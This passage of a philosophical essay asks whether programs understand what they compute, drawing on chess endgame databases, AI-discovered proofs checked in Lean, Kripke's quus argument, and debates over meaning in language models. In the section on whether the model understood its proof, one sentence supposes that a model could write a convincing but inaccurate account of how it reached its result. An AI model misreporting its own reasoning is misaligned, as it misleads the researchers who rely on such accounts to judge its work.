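If the carrying program doesn't understand addition, its author presumably does. But some programs give answers that are certainly correct and that nobody can explain, including their authors, so there is more to settle than whether the program or its authors deserve credit for a correct answer. Wiener worried about this with learning machines, whose play still contained errors, but chess has examples of provably perfect play.

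### Working backwards from checkmate

When only a few pieces are left on the board, a computer can work out the result of every possible position. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who also created the Unix operating system, did this for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells Thompson's explanation of the method:

1. List every legal position with these four pieces. There are about 1.9 million.
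2. Mark with a 0 every position in which the player to move is already checkmated.
3. Take back one move from each of these in every possible way, and mark the resulting positions 1. In these positions, the player to move can give checkmate at once.
4. Take back another move, and look for positions in which every legal move leads to a position that already has a mark. Mark these 2, because the player to move cannot avoid being mated next move.
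5. Carry on in this way until no more positions qualify.

The odd and even rounds use different tests because different players are choosing. The winner can pick the best move, so one move into a marked position is enough. The loser will take any escape, so all the loser's moves must lead to marked positions.

Thompson's program took half a day on a mainframe and marked more than 1.7 million positions. The highest mark was 61, which counts each player's moves separately, so the longest win takes 31 moves. Most of the unmarked positions are draws, often because the rook can capture the queen immediately.

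The marks guarantee perfect play. From a position marked 61, the winner always has a move to one marked 60. Every reply then leads to a position marked 59 or lower, so the numbers keep falling until they reach 0, which is checkmate. The loser can never reach an unmarked position, because every legal move from a position with an even mark leads to a marked one. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's skill at chess, so the programmer needs to know only the rules, including what counts as checkmate.

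### What players learned from the databases

Strong players expected to win easily with the queen. Walter Browne, three times US champion, could not do it within 50 moves from one of the hardest positions. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov also failed, in a hurried attempt in a tournament press room. Peter Leko, a 14-year-old staying at Friedel's house, said it was easy and failed too. The next morning he said he had worked out the strategy in bed, and he then played the ending flawlessly against the computer.

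People can sometimes learn to do what a database does. John Roycroft, a British expert on chess endings, mastered king and rook against king and knight. He then took on two bishops against a knight, a much harder ending whose database covers about 250 million positions and whose longest wins take 66 moves. He studied it with the database's help but did not learn to play it to the database's standard.

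Even experts can fail to understand the winning play with six pieces on the board. In 1991 Lewis Stiller used a computer with 65,536 processors to solve the endgame of rook and bishop against two knights. *Endgame tablebases* (Silver, 2018) describes one position that White wins only by finding 223 accurate moves, ending with the capture of a knight. Experts who played through such wins could not see any strategy in them. The moves looked pointless until, almost 200 moves later, the black king had somehow ended up at the edge of the board.

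The German computer chess journalist Helmut Conrady, with Thompson's help, found a still longer win in 2002, this time with rook and knight against two knights. Of the 17,823,400,766 positions of this ending with White to move, only one, apart from its mirror images, needs 262 moves to mate. Every first move except one particular king move lets Black draw, although the pieces are not in contact and nothing is under threat. If Black's king stood one square to the left, White would need only 121 moves, and if it stood one square to the right, the position would be a draw. Friedel (2015), in *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, thinks it quite likely that "nobody will ever understand the point of the moves".

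Friedel once tested this on Kasparov and four of his analysts. He showed them two positions from the same long win, told them that White had to find a series of only moves to get from one to the other, and asked which position came first. In his own account the positions were 12 moves apart, and in Silver's they were 28 moves apart and came from Stiller's ending. In both accounts, Kasparov laughed and nobody could tell. "They look completely equivalent," he said, according to Silver.

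### Understanding the method and understanding the moves

Anyone who followed the five steps above understands how the database gets its answers and why they must be right. But this understanding does not help explain why White's king must move to that particular square.

One might object that the database does give a reason. The move wins because every possible reply leads to a position that White also wins, and the same is true of every later reply until checkmate. Written out in full, this is a complete proof, which on this view leaves nothing more to understand.

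But in bed that night, Leko found a few ideas that told him what to do in all 1.9 million positions, without memorising them. This is close to the view, mentioned earlier, that understanding is a kind of compression. Nobody has such ideas for the 262-move win. Perhaps none exist, since the rules of chess don't guarantee that every win has a plan behind it. In that case, experts who can't explain the moves aren't missing anything. Friedel leaves open the possibility that a few decades of intense work would be enough, but nobody knows yet whether it would be.

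The 262 moves are correct, but they baffled Thompson and Conrady, who knew the rules of chess and still did not understand why the moves win. Arthur Samuel, who held that nothing comes out of a program except what people have put in, could rightly say that the rules contained the moves. The database does not understand the moves either, because it is a lookup table. Block would call it as unintelligent as his conversation machine, even though no person thought of its entries first.

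Even so, the databases are useful to people who don't understand them. According to Silver, top grandmasters practised against them, hoping to play these endings a little less badly than their opponents.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A chess database settles questions about only one game, but in 2026 AI systems began to produce many correct results in mathematics, where people usually expect an explanation with the answer. On the night of 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *Open No More*, published the next day in Computational Complexity (2026). The system had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems OpenAI gave it.

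Several of these proofs came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In an ordinary proof, the writer skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. In Lean the writer, who may be a person or an AI system, must supply every step, and a program checks that each one follows by fixed rules from a few axioms and the steps before it. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone understands the proof or trusts whoever found it.

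The guarantee covers only the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean. If a writer carelessly defined a class of problems that contained no problems, a theorem that some fast program solves every problem in the class would be true but worthless, and Lean would accept it. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out, when one of the most surprising results appeared, that a person who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what everyone thinks it means. This is much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands what the theorem is about.

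Steps that mathematicians find obvious can also take pages to prove in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow goes through a short proof about programs that use random choices. One step needs nᵏ to be smaller than 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the input and k is a fixed number. People accept this on paper because 2ⁿ is eventually larger. But if k is 3, it is false for every n from 2 to 9 (9³ is 729 and 2⁹ is 512), so a Lean proof has to handle short inputs separately. Another step is that a program can carry out some simple operations quickly. Fortnow thought this so obvious that he left it out when he wrote about the proof in 2025, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean. A formal proof can be complete without containing anything that a mathematician would call the idea.

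A person can also check a proof without understanding it, as Fortnow describes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In 1985, as a new graduate student, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his advisor, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

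### A refutation and its simpler proofs

The surprising result was about a problem called 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition mentions three variables, as in "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With 30 variables there are about a billion possible settings, and each extra variable doubles the number. Some methods are much faster than trying them all, but the running time of every known method still grew like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of the number of variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid this. Researchers called their proposal the Exponential Time Hypothesis and used it in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems were hard too.

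OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis by finding a method for which the fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows. Anthropic published its own refutation almost at once. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies had proofs in Lean. Hexagon, the site that carries Anthropic's paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

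Nobody could have discovered that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false by watching OpenAI's new method run. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider finds that the method does nothing cleverer than try every combination until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions to be satisfied), a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that a computer could hold, it gives the same correct answers as the crudest program anyone could write, so all our reasons for thinking that the method is a breakthrough are in the proof.

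Szeider also read OpenAI's Lean statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper's. The Lean check therefore does not cover the paper's stronger bound, but the weaker one is enough to refute the hypothesis.

By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, without aiming for the best bound. Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the original proof but already thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false, and he recommended O'Donnell's version to readers who wanted to understand why. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively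 to learn about the problem and try out constructions, but that the main ideas were their own.

Others worked out how the refutation affects the papers that had assumed the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is still plausible, can largely replace it. Researchers can still argue in the usual way from the hardness of 3-SAT to the hardness of other problems, but with weaker conclusions.

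If mathematicians wanted only to know which statements are true, most of this work would have been a waste of time, since Lean had already accepted the theorem. The geometer William Thurston explained why they want more in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding of it, and that theorems and proofs are a means to that. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer that checked a huge number of cases. Thurston believed the resulting controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. People wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and they could not learn that from the computer's checking.

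Thurston had also learned this from his own work. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He had supposed that they wanted powerful results to use, but he came to think that they wanted above all to understand things for themselves. In his later work he put more effort into giving other people the ideas they would need to understand.

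### The 3SUM paper

The 3SUM problem shows what this kind of understanding adds to a proof found by a machine. The problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to 0. In the list −7, 2, 5 and 11, the first three do. The method students learn takes about n² steps for n numbers. After decades of work nobody had improved on the exponent 2, and many researchers assumed that nobody could.

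An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depended on the difficulty of a related problem. The model instead found a faster method for that problem, again with no human input. Anthropic showed the method to two specialists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who describe in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) how they worked to understand, simplify and extend it. Their version solves 3SUM in time at most about n¹·⁹⁹⁹². For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about one per cent faster than n². The speedup grows without limit as the lists get longer, so the old assumption is false.

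Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into a problem of multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only a few scattered entries in the answer matter. Fast methods for multiplying tables calculate all the entries together, and calculating only the needed ones one at a time is even slower. The new method uses a fast multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but performs only the operations that affect the needed entries.

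Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods, without success. They can now explain that Coppersmith's method differs because it rests on an identity, due to Arnold Schönhage, that is sparse enough for many operations to be left out. They also know that the trick fails when the tables are not thin enough, and they ask whether other identities could replace Schönhage's or whether something prevents it. They used the method to build a data structure that answers questions about single entries, and to refute three further conjectures. Skemp's pupils, who had "rules without reasons", could do nothing of this kind with the formula for the area of a rectangle.

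Anthropic had the main results checked in Lean only after the paper was complete. The check confirmed them, but the two authors already understood the argument and take full responsibility for it. They did not formalise everything. The versions for real numbers, for example, depend on the ordinary written proof.

### Did the model understand its own proof?

The people who set these models to work did not understand the results themselves. The clearest case is an earlier one, from August 2026, when Claude found a new lower bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeta function that was then unproved. Anthropic reports that the person who prompted it, Jarred Sumner, is not a mathematician. He told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it, so if anyone understood the proof on the day it was finished, it was Claude.

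There are good reasons to say that the model understood the mathematics. Nobody had put the answer in, so it passes the test that Block's machine fails. It also can't have found the answer by going through every possibility, as a chess database does. By Shieber's estimate of about one bit per character, there are some 10⁶⁰⁰ sensible ways to fill a page of 2,000 characters, and the model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis wrote only 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Something must have steered it towards promising ideas. With 3SUM, it chose a multiplication method that worked, where two leading experts had tried others that didn't. We would readily say that a person who did this understood the mathematics, and it seems hard to deny that the model has understanding in the sense of ability.

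Someone on the other side can point out that in the August project, Claude's first session produced 650 ideas, none of which worked, and that for the second it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. A system that makes many well-informed guesses and reliably discards the bad ones may arrive at a correct proof without seeing why it works. The model could then be like Fortnow in Sipser's office, with every step in order but no intuition to offer.

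That description also fits much human research, since mathematicians discard most of their ideas too. A better test is what the finder can do with the proof afterwards. Anthropic published Claude's own explanation of how it reached its result, but a model that has read thousands of accounts of mathematical discovery could probably write a convincing one whether or not it was accurate. Fortnow's remarks about the models' writing are more telling. Readers had complained that OpenAI's papers were badly written, and Fortnow thinks that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up. If he is right, the abilities to find and explain proofs vary separately in these systems, as they do in people, and a correct proof is weak evidence that its finder could explain it.

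An examiner could find out more by changing the problem. They could ask the model which step would fail if the tables in the 3SUM argument were less thin, or give it a version of the proof with a subtle mistake, and check its answers against what Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked out. Good answers would be evidence that the model understands the reasons, the same kind of evidence we have that the two authors do.

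Correct results, even ones its authors do not understand, would not persuade Searle that a program understands its subject, and results in mathematics are especially unlikely to. Lean accepts or rejects a proof purely by the shapes of its symbols, as the man in the Chinese room handles his. In a proof, unlike in a conversation, following the shapes correctly is enough to guarantee that the conclusion follows. A system could therefore prove theorems without error and still leave open whether it knows that the symbols are about numbers.

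## Who decides what counts as an error

Searle supposed that the room's Chinese was faultless, and Block supposed that his machine's replies were all sensible, but neither asked what makes an answer correct. As with the three-digit adder, the same output can be right by one specification and wrong by another, so whether a program makes errors depends on the specification as well as on its output. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nothing in a machine can determine which specification applies. If he is right, anyone who calls a program error-free is relying on what people meant it to do, which seems to support the view that only its authors understand the subject.

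### A machine that prints 5

Suppose an adding machine has given the right total for every sum so far, all with numbers below 57. Someone then types 68 + 57, and it prints 5. We would say it had broken, but 5 would be correct if the machine had been built to compute "quus", a function Kripke defines in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise 5. All the machine's earlier answers would also be correct, and 125 would have been the mistake.

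Kripke discusses machines briefly in that book, partly in a long footnote, and said more about them in a 1984 lecture. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript. It starts from the idea that a machine computes whichever function its outputs match. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some limit N and 0 otherwise, where N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever have to handle a number that large, so everything calculators have done or will do fits nultiplication as well as multiplication.

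A machine has broken down when it no longer does what it is supposed to do, and we can't tell from physics alone what anything is supposed to do. This is Kripke's main objection to the reply that a calculator would go on multiplying larger numbers if it never broke down or ran out of memory. We can say that a calculator is malfunctioning as a multiplier, or as a nultiplier, but not that it is simply malfunctioning. Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the resulting circle. To find out which function a machine computes, we have to ignore its breakdowns, but we can't tell which outputs are breakdowns until we know which function it computes.

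We rarely notice the problem because we know that people made our calculators and what they made them for. If a calculator fell from the sky, Kripke thinks, we would have no such knowledge to rely on.

### Opening the case

Many programmers find this hard to believe. When the philosopher Feser (2012) set out Kripke's argument in a blog post, *kripke contra computationalism*, several readers replied that anyone could settle the matter by looking at the wiring. One, a programmer of ten years, said we could certainly work out whether a calculator found on an alien planet added or "quadded".

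That is right about the machine's behaviour. The carrying program's 200 cases contain nothing about 57, whereas a machine that prints 5 for 68 + 57 must have some part that makes it treat larger numbers differently. Once we find that part, we can predict every answer, but we still don't know whether it is a fault, such as a drop of solder joining two wires, or something the makers wanted. Another reader gave the example of a fuse, which is meant to stop working when the current gets too high, even though that sounds like a defect.

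The wiring doesn't determine what the signals stand for either. One common electronic component with two inputs has a high output voltage whenever at least one input is high, and a low one otherwise. It computes "or" if high voltage stands for "true", but "and" if high voltage stands for "false", because its output is then false whenever at least one input is false.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the usual definition of computing needs only a small and natural addition to avoid circularity. One could try, for example, to list the normal operating conditions in purely physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and a steady power supply, and count only what the machine does under them. That would tell us without circularity what the machine computes, but not whether it ought to compute that. A machine that printed 5 under those conditions would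 count as a working quadder even if its makers had wanted an adder and wired it wrongly.

### Writing the standard down

Software engineers avoid some of these disputes by stating the standard in advance. *The Role of Error in Computer Science* (1989) describes one format, in which a precondition is what holds before an instruction runs and a postcondition is what must hold afterwards. For example, if X is 2 before the computer squares it, X must be 4 afterwards. A cautious engineer might promise only that the output will be the sum of the inputs if both are below 57. By that specification, printing 5 for 68 + 57 is neither correct nor an error, because the engineer promised nothing about inputs of 57 or more.

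A specification differs from a description in what people do when it doesn't match the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (2013) draws on the work of the computer scientist Raymond Turner to explain the difference. If a model of a system doesn't fit the system, we change the model, but if the system doesn't fit its specification, we change the system. Turner says a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Someone who finds the 5 and writes "gives 5 for large numbers" in the manual is describing the machine, while someone who sends the machine for repair is holding it to a specification. Nothing in the machine determines which of these people should do.

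Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that software, unlike a screwdriver or a starter motor, cannot fail to do its job through a defect of its own. One of their examples is a program for factorials. It returns 1 for 0 and multiplies any other number by the factorial of the number below, so 5 gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 1, or 120. If a programmer typed a plus sign in place of the multiplication sign, 5 would give 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1, or 16, even on a working computer. Such a program may be working "correctly for the unintended design", and the error is the programmer's. If the right program gave 16 because a chip had failed, the fault would be in the hardware.

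This supports part of what Samuel said about his checkers program, that its authors deserve both the blame and the credit. A program has a perfect record when its outputs meet a standard, and people choose the standard but not which outputs meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* distinguishes what someone means by "+" from what the sum of 68 and 57 is. The makers of an adding machine decide that it is for adding, but they don't decide whether 68 and 57 make 125, or whether the machine meets the standard they chose.

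### The same question about people

Kripke first used quus to raise a question about people. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57 (if you have, a larger number works just as well). A sceptic asks what makes it true that you have always meant plus, not quus, by "plus". The sceptic agrees that the quus suggestion is wild and surely false, but says that if it is false, some fact about you must show that.

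Your past answers fit both functions. You might say you were following a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic asks whether by "count" you meant "quount". Quounting is the same as counting unless the heap came from joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case, the answer is 5. If you explain counting by some further method, the sceptic will ask the same question about that method.

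Kripke argues that your disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle what you mean either. Your dispositions are limited too, since some numbers are too long for you to take in during your lifetime. Dispositions also include bad habits. Suppose a man regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If his dispositions determine what he means, he is computing some other function without error. To say that he is adding badly, we have to know what he ought to answer, and we can't learn that from what he does answer.

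On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein's solution is that other people supply the standard. We are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with ours in enough cases.

It is hard to argue from Kripke's machine to the view that only a program's authors understand its subject. A programmer can say the machine was for adding, but the sceptic can then ask what makes it true that the programmer meant adding. Kripke's solution puts a person's standard outside them too, so if an outside standard means that a machine can't understand addition, no individual person understands it either.

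Feser instead uses the argument to conclude that nobody can explain the human mind as a program running in the brain, since nothing about the brain would determine which program it was. If he is right, people may have something that machines lack, but his conclusion doesn't identify it. One could say that meaning plus is a basic state of mind that needs no further explanation. Kripke admits that this may be impossible to refute but calls it "desperate", because it leaves unexplained how a finite mind can be in a state that already covers every possible sum.

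### Standards that nobody set

A heart can fail even though nobody designed it. The philosopher Karen Neander, quoted by Floridi and colleagues, says a part of an animal malfunctions when it cannot do what natural selection favoured it for. Dennett relied on the same idea when he defended his robot.

Kripke's supporters have two replies. Burgess thinks that after Darwin we can still say that hearts pump blood, but no longer that they are *for* pumping it. Buechner argues that for any program we suppose natural selection gave us, another would have been just as good for survival. Burgess's reply is hard to accept, since doctors seem to be stating a fact when they say that a heart is failing. Buechner's is stronger, at least for arithmetic, because our ancestors' survival presumably never depended on the difference between plus and quus for very large numbers.

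Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, describes how the philosopher Ruth Millikan uses evolutionary history to fix the meanings of words such as "milk" and "danger". He points out that this is unlikely to work for "wicket keeper", but argues that fixing a few basic terms could be enough if a computer could follow the rules for using the other words. Carrying, for example, takes little more than recognising a digit, writing one down and moving to the next column. If something settled what counts as doing those things correctly, it would also settle the answer to 68 + 57 and every longer sum. Sprevak doesn't claim to have found what settles this, so the sceptic's question remains, but only for a few simple operations.

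Followers of the philosopher David Lewis think that the world makes some functions more natural than others, so our use of "plus" picks out addition and not quus. Burgess compares this to a diamond-cutter's taps, which split a crystal along an existing plane. On this view people's use of the word still matters, but nobody has to decide what it means for large numbers. Burgess finds the idea incredible but offers no argument against it.

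### Customers and examiners

When people do set the standard, they are often not the program's authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of customers who want a phone app to block annoying calls from call centres. The specification might require the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every few days and block calls from those numbers. A call centre that got a new number this morning would still get through. The app would have met its specification without doing what its customers wanted, and they could reasonably ask for a better specification. Similarly, the new owners of the drinks machine in Panama, not its makers, made US quarters count as slugs.

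Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate what it computes and how competent that user must be, but leaves both questions open. People can set a standard with very little understanding of how to meet it. The app's customers only need to know which calls annoy them. The rules of chess make the 262-move win correct, but no chess player can explain the moves.

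Even if people set every standard that programs meet, it doesn't follow that only those people understand the subject. An examination board decides what an exam covers and which answers earn marks, but nobody concludes from this that the pupils don't understand the subject.

Someone who thinks only the authors understand can say that pupils use the standard in ways that machines don't. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which draws on Wittgenstein, argues that a machine can produce outputs that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition. On this account, following a rule requires taking part in a practice where other people can assess you, correct you and ask for your reasons. A pupil can find a slip in her own work, or correctly object that the examiner has marked 125 wrong, and a calculator can do neither. This is a good reason to treat pupils and calculators differently, but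 it depends on what pupils can do with a standard, not on where the standard came from. Denying that a program understands would take a separate argument if the program could find its own slips and defend its answers.

### Standards for a trained model

When a hand-written program goes wrong, people can compare what they wanted with the specification, the specification with the code, and the code with what the computer did. Engineers who train a model to add have no written rules to check this way, only the target of matching the totals in their examples.

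Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, compare training examples to the past sums in Kripke's argument. Any finite set of examples fits addition and also endlessly many other functions. The adding models they describe were nearly perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. We could call such a model a faulty adder, or say that it computes, almost faultlessly, a function that matches addition only up to a certain length. Its makers wanted addition, so by their standard it is faulty, but we could not learn that from the examples alone, or from a longer test, which only adds more examples. Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker, whom other people go on correcting, with a model under test, which is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments.

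The training target can also differ from what people want. A language model's basic target is to predict the next piece of a text. If most writers on a subject make the same mistake, a model that repeats it meets that target, but a user who asked for the truth will count it as an error. Although engineers chose the target and the user chose the standard for judging the answer, nobody chose the computation that produced it.

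## Who the authors of a trained model are

The view that only a program's authors understand its subject fits a program whose rules somebody wrote, like the carrying program. Software that writes sentences used to have authors of this kind too. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the examples of a railway sign that composes its own status messages and a system that turns a weather simulation into a written forecast. Engineers build such systems so that each sentence matches the data, and the sentences get their meaning from that design. Similarly, the programmers of Shakey, a robot that could carry out commands in the early 1970s, worked out by hand how its symbols related to the world (Nunes and Antunes, 2024, *Machines of Meaning*).

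Nobody does this for the language model behind a chatbot. If it has authors, they must be among the engineers who trained it, the writers whose text it learned from, and the people who judged its answers.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual stages of training. Engineers start with a network whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, are random. They collect up to trillions of tokens of text and have the network predict each token from the ones before it.

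Suppose the text is "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and after "of" the network gives "Spain" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6. A procedure calculates a small change to each parameter that should reduce the error, makes the changes, and moves on to more text. If the probability of "Spain" later reaches 0.9, the error will be about 0.1. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the next token.

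This produces a model that continues texts but is not yet a helpful assistant. Engineers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, some written by people and some by larger models. People then compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. They can't judge every answer, so engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Increasingly, the preferences come from another AI system instead of from people.

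Mathematics and programming allow a different kind of training, because a program called a verifier can check the answers. The verifier might give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. Its average score is −0.5, so the two successes are 1.5 above average and the six failures are 0.5 below. Training then makes answers like the successes more likely and answers like the failures less likely.

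The finished model prints 734 for 478 + 256 after a long calculation with its parameters. The engineers wrote the procedure that changed those parameters, but they wrote no instruction to carry a 1.

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, imagines an older kind of program that draws "red circle on the sea" by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can make only 27 pictures, and its makers could have listed them all. A trained model can draw a different sea every time, and nobody has listed the possible results. Havlík argues that language models do understand meanings, but this contrast supports only the weaker conclusion that their engineers did not supply the answers.

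### What the engineers understand

Engineers choose the network, the data and the order of training, and they understand why training reduces the error. That knowledge is not specific to any subject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, note that people have trained networks of the same general design on images, brain scans and proteins as well as text. An engineer can therefore produce a model that answers questions about Japanese grammar without knowing any Japanese.

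Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a better argument for treating the engineers as the authors. A very precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, but the reading still means that temperature because the makers intended every reading to represent the temperature shown. The makers of a chatbot might likewise intend everything it writes to have its ordinary meaning. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team could build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. They find it odd to conclude that only the chatbot's words would mean anything.

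This is less odd if people's purposes give machines their meanings, as with the drinks machine that went to Panama. But even if the engineers' general intention gives the words their meaning, that doesn't show that the engineers understand the answers, just as the maker of a thermometer doesn't need to know today's temperature.

### The octopus on the cable

The people who wrote the training text understood many of the subjects they wrote about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model can't learn the meaning of that text just by learning to predict it. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker uses it to communicate. What the speaker communicates concerns something outside language, and text contains only the language.

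They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well enough. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned ropes and nails, so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

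When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story is a poor guide to what they can do. But they were also trained on ratings and checkable tasks, so their success doesn't show that Bender and Koller were wrong about models trained only to predict text. The argument doesn't cover models that learn from more than text.

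The story also makes it hard to credit B with the octopus's messages. B wrote "Cool idea, great job!" about other things and has never heard of the catapult. Bender and Koller say that A supplies all the meaning, because she assumes the words come from someone who meant them.

### Words that mean what a library's books mean

Lederman and Mahowald look for a way to credit the people who wrote a model's training text. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, for passing on what people have written. In the version they call bibliotechnism, a model has no beliefs or intentions, and its words have meaning only because its sources do. Similarly, if a page from a biography of Shakespeare blew into a faulty photocopier, his name on the copy would still refer to him.

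Language models, however, write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address this by comparing two simple programs. One picks words at random from a large collection of texts. If it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would keep its meaning, but the sentence as a whole would be a fluke, like a sentence the wind had drawn in sand. The other program takes that sentence and replaces Shakespeare's name with a random one. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

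They argue that language models preserve something similar, which they call intelligibility. A model trained on sensible text writes sensible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. A model's new sentences can therefore inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training text.

But the writers don't supply the new sentence's claim. Block's test is whether someone had already thought of this answer to this question, and perhaps nobody had ever thought that Obama was born in 1564. The same applies to new sentences that are true. The people who wrote about 3SUM before 2026 gave the words in Claude's faster method their meanings, but none of them had thought of the method.

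Lederman and Mahowald then raise a difficulty themselves. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction, and who seems to be Robespierre. Presumably no writer had called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. A stronger example would be a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters and names the picture's parts, because the things it names would also be new.

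They consider several people who might have given the name its reference:

- The raters might have, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without any training on ratings could do the task about as well.
- The person who wrote the prompt might have intended the name to stand for whoever the facts described. But if a program that prints random words had produced the same prompt by luck, they think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
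- Readers might give the name its reference by the way they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising idea, but readers can also make sense of marks left by the wind, which mean nothing.

They suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. They take this as evidence that models have intentions, at least for people who give some credence to Dennett and McCarthy's idea that a system has intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well.

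A defender of the library view could answer with the example of a short program that goes through an encyclopedia and replaces each person's name with an invented one. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to Robespierre in his entry, though the program has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that the programmer meant the new names to work that way, whereas nobody wrote a name-swapping rule for GPT-4. The disagreement is then over whether a name can refer to someone when no person or machine intended it to.

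### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions are essential to meaning, and they conclude that what language models write is strictly meaningless. They imagine a woman, Sita, saying, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. They think most people would still say that Sita said something false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" meant.

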